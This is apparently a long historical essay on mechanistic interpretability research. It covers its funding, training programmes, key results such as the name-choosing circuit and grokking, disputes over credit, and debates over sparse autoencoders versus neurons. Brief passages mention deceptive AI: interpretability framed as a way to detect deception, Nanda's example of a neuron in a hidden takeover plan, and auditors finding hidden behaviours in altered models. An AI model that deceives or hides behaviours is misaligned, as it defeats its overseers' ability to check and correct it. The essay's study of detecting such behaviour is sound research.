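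Harvard professors Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas planned to study whether language models form an internal picture of the person they are talking to, and of themselves as separate agents, according to Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research*. Their smaller grant from the Longtermism Fund was mostly for a computer cluster and for hiring students or postdoctoral researchers. Giving What We Can says they hoped for a dashboard that would display an AI system's internal picture of its user and itself. The fund valued the dashboard idea because it might help developers detect deception.

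| Recipient | Award date | Amount | Grant page |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Bau, Northeastern | November 2022 | $562,128 over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| Sam Marks, in Bau's laboratory | September 2023 | $116,072 as announced, later revised | Open Philanthropy |
| Wattenberg and Viégas, Harvard | January 2024 | $1,000,000 over two years | Good Ventures |
| Wattenberg and Viégas, Harvard (Longtermism Fund) | Not stated | $110,000 | Giving What We Can |
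| David Bau, Northeastern | 2024 | $1,095,017 over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| Atticus Geiger's research group | September 2024 | $737,000 over two years | Good Ventures |

The three Northeastern grants in the table total about $1.77 million, not counting Bau's share of the April 2022 awards. That is a lot for one laboratory, but the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Northeastern $9 million for a related project, the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared platform that lets researchers inspect the internal computations of large language models. Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* names Bau as the project's principal investigator. The comparison is rough because the NSF was paying for equipment and staff that researchers across the country would use.

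### Training newcomers

Professors mostly hire people who are already on an academic path. MATS offered another way into the field by pairing newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months. It covered AI safety in general, but interpretability was one of its most popular subjects. According to the *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, a fifth of that summer's final projects involved mechanistic interpretability. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 52% of presentations in the following winter's programme featured interpretability. The subject may have become more popular, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the second includes every kind of interpretability and counts presentations instead of projects.

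Mentors evaluated 56 of their own students in the winter programme and thought 77% of them could be the first author of a paper at a top conference. The extension that followed, in which some participants continued their research for four more months, gives firmer evidence than these predictions. The extension grew from 26 people to 36, and 75% of them published something, though the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* counts forum posts and code as well as papers.

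Few of these newcomers had doctorates. In a survey of alumni of the first four MATS programmes, 40% of respondents had only a bachelor's degree and 20% had a PhD, according to the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*. At the time of the survey, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. These figures cover all of AI safety, not just interpretability, and people who had left the field may have been less likely to reply.

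Small grants supported people between jobs. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists $60,000 for Adam Shimi to spend a year moving from theoretical computer science into AI alignment. That grant was not for interpretability, but later ones were. In *Arthur Conmy*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, an offshoot of the Long-Term Future Fund, lists a $52,000 grant from July 2023. It paid for Conmy to work with Neel Nanda for six months on a question left over from a paper Conmy had helped write at Redwood Research.

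Redwood, an AI safety group in Berkeley, also ran a programme in the winter of 2022–23 that aimed to recruit 30 to 50 people to explain small pieces of behaviour in language models. Universities had less formal routes into the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention student societies at elite institutions where members discussed existential risk and mechanistic interpretability over free meals.

Nanda's career shows how these routes connected. After graduating from Cambridge, he did several research internships, worked with Olah at Anthropic, and then left to do independent research and write introductions to the field. Open Philanthropy gave him $70,000 for independent work on interpretability. He then joined Google DeepMind, where he eventually led the mechanistic interpretability team. Wiblin says in his introduction to a later interview that Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers, seven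 of whom were by then at major AI companies.

When Filan, another AI safety researcher, asked why he did this work, Nanda first said it was "really fun". He also thought people might soon build systems as intelligent as humans without being able to tell whether those systems were deceiving them. He expected interpretability to reduce existential risk mainly by letting researchers examine a particular system, and was less sure that a better general science of deep learning would make the world safer.

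### Forums, chat servers and the logit lens

Nanda worried that his research might speed up AI. A group designing a rival to the transformer had compared its design with induction heads, and he thought research on those heads might have inspired it. He was more comfortable publishing work on small models than work that could directly improve the largest ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that some people in the alignment community opposed publishing any interpretability research, while others wanted more contact with universities.

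Most of this research circulated on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in a Slack group, and on a Discord server with its own reading group. A newcomer could read a result the day somebody posted it and ask the author about it, without waiting for a conference. However, the work did not have to satisfy reviewers who knew the earlier literature. Many language researchers did not know the community existed, and some of its members mistakenly assumed that those researchers were absent because they were not interested.

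The logit lens started in this way. In August 2020 a writer with the pseudonym nostalgebraist described it on LessWrong, more than a year before Open Philanthropy's request for proposals. The logit lens applies W_U, the output matrix that a transformer normally uses only on its final vector, after every layer:

scores after layer ℓ = W_U N(x_ℓ)

where x_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ and N is the rescaling that the model applies before its output.

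Suppose a model is given the text "The capital of France is". After an early layer, the lens might give "France" a score of 2 and "Paris" a score of 1 (the numbers are invented). If a later layer adds 3 to the score for "Paris", the lens shows that the answer changed at that layer. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the vectors soon stopped resembling the current word and began to resemble guesses about the next one, which the later layers refined.

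The logit lens needs no training, so it can't learn the task on its own as a probe can. But it relies on early layers representing words the same way the last layer does. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose and colleagues found that they often don't, and trained a small correction for each layer. Like a probe, the logit lens can't show whether later layers use what it reveals. Academic researchers adopted it anyway, and Saphra and Wiegreffe place it in the same family as the probes of the 2010s.

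### A circuit for choosing a name

The best-known result from Redwood was a circuit in GPT-2 small, a public model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A person could find it by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and choosing the one left.

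The researchers measured performance as the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, which means that the right name typically got about 35 times (e^3.56) as much probability as the wrong one. To find out which heads were responsible, they started at the output and worked backwards, using a form of activation patching that changes only the signal from one component to another. They identified 26 heads and sorted them into seven classes:

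| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record which token came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Notice that "John" has already appeared |
| Induction heads | 4 | Notice the same thing, using the previous-token records |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
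| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the main name movers stop working |

To the researchers' surprise, performance fell by only about 5% when they disabled all three name movers, because backup heads took over. Anyone who had tested the name movers only by removing them would have concluded that they hardly mattered.

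Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. To test faithfulness, they replaced the activations of every head outside the circuit with averages from sentences in which no name was repeated. The circuit alone kept 87% of the original difference between the scores. To test completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and checked that the two still behaved alike. If they had left out the backup heads, for example, removing the name movers would have ruined the circuit but barely affected the model. To test minimality, they checked that every head in the circuit made a difference in at least some conditions.

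The circuit did well on completeness when the researchers removed heads at random. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model very differently, so the circuit was still incomplete. The explanation nevertheless led them to a correct prediction. If the model chooses a name by avoiding the repeated one, mentioning Mary a second time should cause more errors. With an extra sentence about Mary, the model ranked the wrong name higher about 23% of the time, compared with less than 1% before.

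The 87% figure also calls for caution. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed that such scores can change a great deal with small choices about how researchers disable the rest of the model. The circuit also explains only one narrow task in a small model, using sentences built from templates.

Conmy's grant concerned the negative name movers, which seem to work against the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023), by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, examined one of them and found that it lowers a word's score when the word has already appeared in the text and earlier layers are predicting it again. This stops the model from repeating words too confidently, which helps with most text but hurts in this task.

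Open Philanthropy had supported Redwood with general grants, so effective altruist money probably paid for much of the research on the name circuit. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the name circuit paper, was a long-standing adviser to Open Philanthropy. He is also listed with Bergal and Beckstead on the forum version of the section on measuring risks in the 2021 request for proposals. The research drew on Anthropic's earlier work on induction heads and on activation patching, which language researchers had used since 2020.

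### Addition on a circle

Steinhardt also co-wrote *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a study of modular addition that Sharkey and colleagues later used to show why researchers shouldn't guess how a network works. Nanda had posted an early version on the Alignment Forum with Tom Lieberum in August 2022.

"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" (2023) studied a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The network was trained on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon memorised these but still failed on the others, and only after thousands more steps did it learn to answer nearly all of those correctly. Researchers at OpenAI had earlier discovered this delayed improvement and named it grokking.

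Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents the inputs a and b by the sines and cosines of wa and wb, and then combines them with the formulas for adding angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

To score each possible answer c, it computes

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

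This is largest when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens when c is the right remainder.

On a clock with only five numbers, for example, each step is 72 degrees, so 3 + 4 gives 7 × 72 = 504 degrees, which is the same as 144 after a full turn. The answer 2 is also at 144 degrees, so its score is cos 0° = 1. The answers 1 and 3 are 72 degrees away and score 0.31, while 0 and 4 are 144 degrees away and score −0.81. The network would output 2, the remainder when 7 is divided by 5.

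With 113 numbers, one frequency isn't enough. If k is 1, neighbouring answers are only about 3 degrees apart, so the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores 0.998. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the neighbour scores about −2, because an answer that is close at one frequency is far at others.

The evidence came from several parts of the network. The weights that represent the input numbers consisted almost entirely of waves at a few frequencies, and most neurons responded to just one of the five key frequencies. When the researchers removed the key frequencies from the network's output, its answers got worse, while removing the others slightly improved them.

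They could then track the method's development during training by measuring how well the network did with only the five key frequencies and how well it did without them. The new method began to form alongside the memorised answers, long before the network's answers on unseen pairs improved. It developed mostly gradually, and accuracy on those pairs jumped only when training had removed most of the memorisation.

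Few studies have explained an entire trained network in this much detail, but the network had only one layer and was trained on a task with a neat mathematical solution. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that some similar networks solve the task differently, by averaging the two inputs' positions on the circle instead of adding their angles.

### What the money changed

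Little evidence suggests that the grants created new research topics. Olah's suggestions continued the Circuits thread, ROME appeared before the awards, and the puzzle of grokking came from OpenAI. The Harvard project on how models represent themselves is a possible exception, because it closely fits a safety funder's concerns. But Wattenberg and Viégas had spent years building tools to show what networks represent, and the dashboard was their own goal.

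The case for Redwood is stronger. Its founders set it up to reduce risks from AI, and it used donors' money to have several people study one behaviour in GPT-2 small. That model is free and runs on modest equipment, so a university group could have afforded the same experiments. Academic researchers already had patching and a long interest in grammar, but they had not produced a circuit this detailed for a language model. Redwood may have made this happen sooner.

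The grants and programmes probably most affected who entered the field. Without them, someone with a bachelor's degree in another subject would usually have needed a doctoral place or a company job before spending months on interpretability. Some would have found one, but the records can't show how many. For professors such as Bau and Belinkov, who already had laboratories and other funders, the money more likely paid for additional students, computers and time.

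The share of the field that effective altruists were funding by 2024 is harder to estimate. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention millions of dollars in grants, but that figure doesn't show what share of researchers the grants supported. Grant lists name professors but not the number of students funded, MATS counted people working in all areas of AI safety, and employees of Anthropic and DeepMind drew company salaries. The total number of researchers also depends on whether it includes academics who had studied language models for years before calling their work mechanistic.

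## Disputes over credit, and sparse autoencoders as a test case, 2022–2026

Many academics who had studied language models for years thought the newcomers were repeating their work without citing it. It is hard to tell from missing citations where the field's ideas came from, because one group may have borrowed a method from another without saying so, or the two may have reached it separately.

### The language researchers' complaint

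Most of the complaints that Saphra and Wiegreffe collected from social media date from 2023, when mechanistic interpretability researchers were starting to publish at academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, welcomed a paper on controlling language models through their internal representations, but objected that it ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". In 2024 Tim Davidson wrote of seeing the newcomers "rediscover manifolds with non-trivial topologies in real time" and recommended a paper that would let them skip some steps.

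A few irritated posts can't establish how common the problem was, but Saphra and Wiegreffe also point out that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their history of language model research in 2021 or 2022. A student who relied on these guides would miss most of the probing literature, including its mistakes. By 2019 language researchers knew that a badly designed probe could seem to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. Anyone who used probes without knowing this might repeat the error.

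Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, made a similar complaint from inside the AI safety community. He published a series of essays called *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* on the Alignment Forum in early 2023. He thought safety researchers working on interpretability had become isolated and had renamed subjects that others already studied. One of his examples was superposition, which he compared to older research on entanglement, the mixing of several properties in the same units of a network.

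The comparison is only partly fair. A network can mix two features across two neurons without storing more features than it has neurons, as when someone rotates the axes of a layer. Superposition means that the network also stores more features than it has neurons. The older research was still relevant, and readers of the newer papers would have benefited from knowing about it.

Casper also criticized researchers for explaining tiny networks or hand-picked examples and seldom showing that their explanations were useful in practice. He wanted interpretability methods to compete with simpler ones on tasks an engineer might care about. This became the main argument about sparse autoencoders two years later.

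The complaint about credit so far rests on individual cases. A citation count could test it, but neither Saphra and Wiegreffe nor Kowalska and Kwaśnicka made one. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka counted publications, which measures how fast the field grew but not whom its members cited. A useful citation count would take a sample of mechanistic papers, identify the earlier work each should have cited, and compare them with language researchers' papers on the same subjects, because language researchers also omit relevant work. The count would also have to include forum posts.

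### Who invented activation patching

The best-documented case is activation patching, which Neel Nanda's guide credited to ROME, although Vig's and Geiger's groups had both used it in 2020.

Belinkov co-wrote both the Vig paper and ROME. ROME also describes its method as a kind of causal mediation analysis and cites Vig and colleagues, so anyone who followed its references would have found the earlier work. The most likely explanation is that Nanda credited the paper that people around him were reading.

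Researchers at the Palo Alto Research Center, Harvard, the Technion and Stanford were using this method, one of the field's central ones, two years before ROME. A student who believed the guide would wrongly trace it to a paper with effective altruist funding, since ROME acknowledges a grant from Open Philanthropy.

### What the newcomers said in reply

According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, mechanistic researchers answered that their detailed explanations gave a deeper understanding of how models behave. Induction heads are good evidence for this. Language researchers had already described attention heads with predictable behavior, but Olsson and colleagues explained how a pair of heads in different layers worked together. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who are critical of the newcomers in other respects, say that the discovery excited language researchers. Redwood Research's 2022 account of the circuit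 for choosing a name also went further than earlier descriptions of single heads.

The claim that the newcomers asked new questions is harder to defend. They were especially interested in how abilities develop during training, as in Nanda's study of grokking, but language researchers had been publishing on this since at least 2019.

The newcomers became less isolated. They began submitting papers to the main machine learning conferences, and in 2024 Nanda, Geiger and the language researcher Mor Geva helped organise a workshop on mechanistic interpretability at one of them. In 2023 BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to discuss the divide on a panel, and Belinkov publicly asked them to submit their work to language conferences. Nanda conceded on the panel that few did. One obstacle was the Association for Computational Linguistics' policy on preprints, which it has since relaxed.

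Many language researchers began to call their own work mechanistic. Andreas wrote in 2024 that he still didn't understand how mechanistic interpretability differed from other interpretability work, and that the difference seemed to be mainly about "the authors' social network".

### Sparse coding before transformers

Sparse autoencoders are a good test of these arguments because their underlying idea passed through neuroscience, computer science and language research before AI safety groups took it up. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each item will have one meaning, even if individual neurons in the model have several.

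The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field published the basic idea in 1996. They wanted to know why many cells in the visual cortex respond to short edges at a particular place and angle. They supposed that the brain describes each scene with as few active cells as possible, and looked for a set of patterns that would allow this. If x is a small patch of a photograph, φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the patterns, and aᵢ is the amount of pattern i in the patch, they minimised

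E = ‖x − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

The first term measures how badly the patterns reproduce the patch. The second penalises the use of many patterns at once, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. After training on photographs of natural scenes, most patterns looked like short edges, similar to the ones those cells respond to. In 1997 Olshausen and Field extended the method to dictionaries with more patterns than the data has dimensions. Researchers would later need such dictionaries for superposition.

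Language researchers adopted the idea to make word vectors easier to interpret. In 2015 Manaal Faruqui and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University converted ordinary word vectors into longer ones in which most of the numbers were zero. In 2018 Anant Subramanian and colleagues did the same with a sparse autoencoder, five years before the technique became popular in mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the 2018 paper and six other works published between 2018 and 2023 as evidence that language researchers had long been interested in sparse encoding. Some of those works used sparsity for other purposes, which makes the list weaker evidence than it appears. One looked for a small set of neurons to intervene on.

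Sanjeev Arora and colleagues at Princeton came closer to the later idea of superposition. In a paper released in 2016 and published in 2018, they argued that the vector for an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its senses, which they described as lying in "linear superposition". The vector for "tie", for example, would combine vectors for a piece of clothing, a drawn match and the act of fastening something. They used sparse coding to recover the senses, with a dictionary of about 2,000 items and at most five items for each word.

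In 2021 Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Olshausen and Yann LeCun applied sparse coding to the vectors inside BERT, a transformer. Some of their dictionary items distinguished the senses of a single word, while others, mostly in later layers, responded to longer patterns in the text. Olshausen, one of the inventors of sparse coding, had earlier applied it to photographs. His work with it on transformers came a year before any safety group published on the method.

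Olshausen directs the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience at Berkeley, which has no connection with Redwood Research. Olah and his colleagues had presented their early circuits work there, so the two groups had some contact. Olshausen's work on sparse coding was already famous, so the visit is not evidence that Olah got the idea from him.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Olshausen and Field had to search for the best amounts separately for every patch. A sparse autoencoder learns to estimate them in a single step. If x is now the list of activations in one layer of a model, the autoencoder computes

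f = ReLU(W_e x + b)
x̂ = W_d f

where f holds the strength of each feature and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of W_d is one item in the dictionary. Training adjusts both matrices and the biases b to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The columns of W_d have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making every f tiny and every column long.

In an invented example, a layer with two neurons stores three features in directions 120 degrees apart:

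d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

If only the second feature is active, with strength 2, the neurons' activations are (−1, 1.732). Each neuron takes part in more than one feature, so neither has a single meaning. Suppose the autoencoder has learned the right three directions and λ is 0.1. Several lists of strengths would reconstruct the activations well:

| Strengths (f₁, f₂, f₃) | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
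|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (0, 1.95, 0) | 0.0025 | 0.195 | 0.1975 |

The first two reproduce the activations perfectly, but the true answer has the lower penalty. The third has a lower penalty still, because it slightly understates the feature. Researchers call this understatement shrinkage, and some later sparse autoencoders avoid it by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number of the strongest features.

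The single step can also underestimate features that are active together. A simple encoder could multiply the activations by each direction, which gives −1, 2 and −1, and use the ReLU to remove the negative numbers, which leaves the right answer. But if the first two features are both active with strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.866), the products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the encoder gives each feature only half its true strength. Olshausen and Field's slower search would recover almost the full strength of both. Safety groups accepted this loss of accuracy because they wanted to process billions of activations.

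### From Conjecture to Anthropic

After Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared in September 2022, the obvious question was whether anyone could recover the overlapping features from a trained model. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety start-up in London, posted a first answer on the Alignment Forum that December. They showed that a sparse autoencoder could find known features in superposition in artificial data, then tried the method on a small language model whose true features were unknown.

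Two larger studies followed within weeks of each other in autumn 2023. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, including Sharkey, trained autoencoders on the residual stream of small public models and used another language model to write and score descriptions of the learned features. These features scored better than individual neurons and directions from standard statistical methods. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their autoencoder decomposed the neurons' activity into more than 4,000 features, including one for DNA sequences and one for Hebrew.

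Mechanistic researchers credited earlier work on sparse autoencoders fairly well. Cunningham and colleagues said that Sharkey's report had motivated their work, and also cited Yun's study and Olshausen and Field. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, which in 2024 applied sparse autoencoders to the network from the Circuits thread, credits Olshausen and Field for the method and Arora for the idea of superposition. Mechanistic researchers acknowledged neuroscientists better than, in the view of language researchers, they had acknowledged work on probes.

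| Work | What it studied | Funding or employer |
|---|---|---|
| Olshausen and Field, 1996 | Patches of photographs | US National Institute of Mental Health |
| Arora and colleagues, 2018 | Word vectors | US National Science Foundation; US Office of Naval Research; Simons Foundation |
| Yun and colleagues, 2021 | BERT | Facebook (employer of some authors) |
| Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, 2022 | Artificial data; a small language model | Conjecture (employer) |
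| Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | Small public language models | Long-Term Future Fund; Open Philanthropy; MATS; computing from CoreWeave; credits from OpenAI |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | A one-layer transformer | Anthropic (employer) |

Through 2021, public agencies, a foundation for basic science and a technology company paid for the work in the table. The next three projects were all at companies or groups concerned with AI safety. Conjecture's investors included Sam Bankman-Fried, and effective altruist funds directly supported two of Cunningham's co-authors. The movement helped pay for the research that made the method popular, but not for the idea or its first use on a transformer.

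### Scaling up in 2024

In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model it was selling. Lee points out in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (2024) that much of the earlier interpretability work had used models too small to have practical uses. Anthropic's largest dictionary had about 34 million items. The researchers found features for immunology, coding errors, deception and bioweapons, and tested whether some of the features affected the model's behaviour. When they added the Golden Gate Bridge feature to the model's internal vectors, the model talked about the bridge whatever the question was. Anthropic let the public try this version for a day.

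That is causal evidence that a feature influences the output, but it does not show that the dictionary is complete or that its features are the ones the model itself uses to compute. Casper had published his predictions before the paper came out, and he said afterwards that it had done less than he expected because it didn't show the method outperforming others at a practical task.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out how much the autoencoders left out. When researchers replaced the activations in one layer of a language model with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model usually predicted text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Explaining a circuit would mean inserting autoencoders in several layers, which could make the model's predictions even worse.

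The usual way of reporting results hid this. Researchers often compared the damage from the autoencoder with the damage from deleting the layer's output altogether. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.4 with the autoencoder and 10 with the output deleted. Then

(10 − 2.4)/(10 − 2.0) = 0.95

and a paper could say that the autoencoder recovered 95% of the loss. But a rise of 0.4 means that the right word typically gets only about two-thirds (e^−0.4) of its former probability, which is a large step backwards for a good model. Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on sparse autoencoders, agreed that this measure gave misleadingly large numbers. He thought researchers should also judge whether people could explain the features. Nanda agreed with much of Bushnaq's point too, but said it was hard to convert losses into computing power accurately.

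Treating the dictionary as a list of separate items also loses information about how features relate. In some language models, the features for the days of the week lie on a circle, in order. A dictionary with a separate entry for each day would miss that order, even if it were complete. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the hypothesis can't account for this arrangement because it treats the features' relative positions as unimportant.

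### The comparison with simple probes

By 2025 researchers were running the kind of test Casper had asked for. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues, including Nanda, compared probes built on sparse autoencoder features with probes built on raw activations, on 113 datasets. They chose conditions where the features might help, such as few examples or unreliable labels. The features gave no consistent advantage.

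Nanda's team at Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoder features were worse than an ordinary linear probe at detecting harmful requests, especially when the requests differed from those in the training data. In March 2025 the team said it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. A Stanford group that included Atticus Geiger and Christopher Manning compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering a model's behaviour. Sparse autoencoders did poorly at both, and asking the model in the prompt steered it better than they did.

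Manning had helped invent the structural probe in 2019, and Geiger had developed interchange interventions. Language researchers had complained that the newcomers ignored strong baselines. Some of the most damaging evidence against sparse autoencoders, the newcomers' favourite method, came from comparing them with those baselines.

The result makes sense mathematically because an autoencoder's features, like a network's later layers, can only make existing information easier to find, and the reconstruction errors show that some information is lost. Companies had similar results. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast with staff of the interpretability start-up Goodfire, discusses cases in which classifiers on raw activations outperformed autoencoder features at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data.

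The best argument for sparse autoencoders, which these tests don't cover, is that they can suggest things nobody thought to test for. This was the purpose Olah described in Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for proposals. Training a probe, by contrast, requires already knowing what to look for and having labelled examples of it. But a sparse autoencoder is useful for this purpose only if its suggestions are reliable. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* notes that different teams got different dictionaries from the same model, and that a feature researchers had labelled "God" might also respond to text that was vaguely awe-inspiring or had no obvious connection with religion.

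Sparse autoencoders can find features that look meaningful in transformers with random weights. A random network may produce such features because the text itself has a sparse structure, which the network passes on. Some features in trained models clearly reflect what the model has learned, but the usual summary scores often can't distinguish them from features that don't. Adebayo and colleagues had used random weights to test saliency maps in 2018, and language researchers had done the same with probes, so this was another lesson the field had to relearn.

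### Cammarata changes his mind

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata questioned the reason for using sparse autoencoders. He had helped write *Zoom In* and the curve detector papers at OpenAI, and now worked at Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he called a working hypothesis, he argued that he and others had misread the early evidence for superposition, and that researchers could study most neurons directly.

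Cammarata started with the famous InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, as the V-shape explanation would predict. These new examples matter more than the theme, because a person can invent a common theme for almost any set of pictures. In a revision on 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

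Cammarata also reconsidered the circuit of car and dog neurons with which *Zoom In* introduced superposition. He says it was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that no later part of the network uses the combination of dog neurons to recover the car feature. If he is right, the network was not storing the car feature in those neurons.

Cammarata's retraining experiments are better evidence than either rereading. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable. He retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the original layer hard to interpret, changing the architecture should not have fixed it. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented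 broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than combinations of unrelated things.

Cammarata's alternative explanation is recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think its meanings were arbitrary.

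For language models, he estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons had one main job, 7% had two related jobs and 2–4% remained unexplained, counting positive and negative activations separately. Earlier studies had found neurons much less interpretable, though the comparison needs care. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. OpenAI's project of the same year, which Cammarata started, counted only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL as interpretable. He now says that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model have one main meaning.

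The two GPT-2 figures measure different things. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains that the earlier one is the share of neurons, 5,203 out of about 307,000, for which GPT-4 could write a short description that accounted for more than half the variation in the neuron's activity. A neuron may have one main meaning and still fail that test if many of its weaker activations are unrelated to the description. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on how many weak activations he counts and on what he treats as one thing. Better tools also changed some classifications. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated functions until he noticed that it was often predicting the word "boat", which he had missed because his software analyzed only the preceding text.

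### Tests of the new claim

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) supplied more evidence from Goodfire in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its neurons for each token. When they deleted the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations on each run, the loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, which another model used to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. In passages that strongly activated a neuron, simulating its behaviour from the description repaired 73% as much of the damage from removing it as the best possible simulation could.

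These tests are stricter than asking whether a description sounds right, but each is incomplete. The 95% comes from comparing passages that activate the neuron with random text, which is easier than telling them from similar passages that don't activate it. A percentage change in loss can also make damage look small, as Bushnaq had warned about autoencoders. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several meanings, and claim only that the number is small enough to study.

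Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at how neurons affect the model's output. They describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that responds to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

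In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested individual neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples, a weakness they share with sparse autoencoders. Neurons also steered models about as well as methods that require training, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models.

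Nanda called Cammarata's work interesting but, according to IBTimes UK, "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose, and that several of the examples still had more than one meaning. He also doubted that anyone could guarantee a complete explanation. In an example that Hindustan Times attributes to him, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks, and a correct label for each neuron wouldn't reveal the plan.

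testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a related problem. One of the original reasons for reverse engineering language models was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had tried. Researchers describe neurons using the text they have, and those descriptions may not hold for the unusual inputs that matter most for safety.

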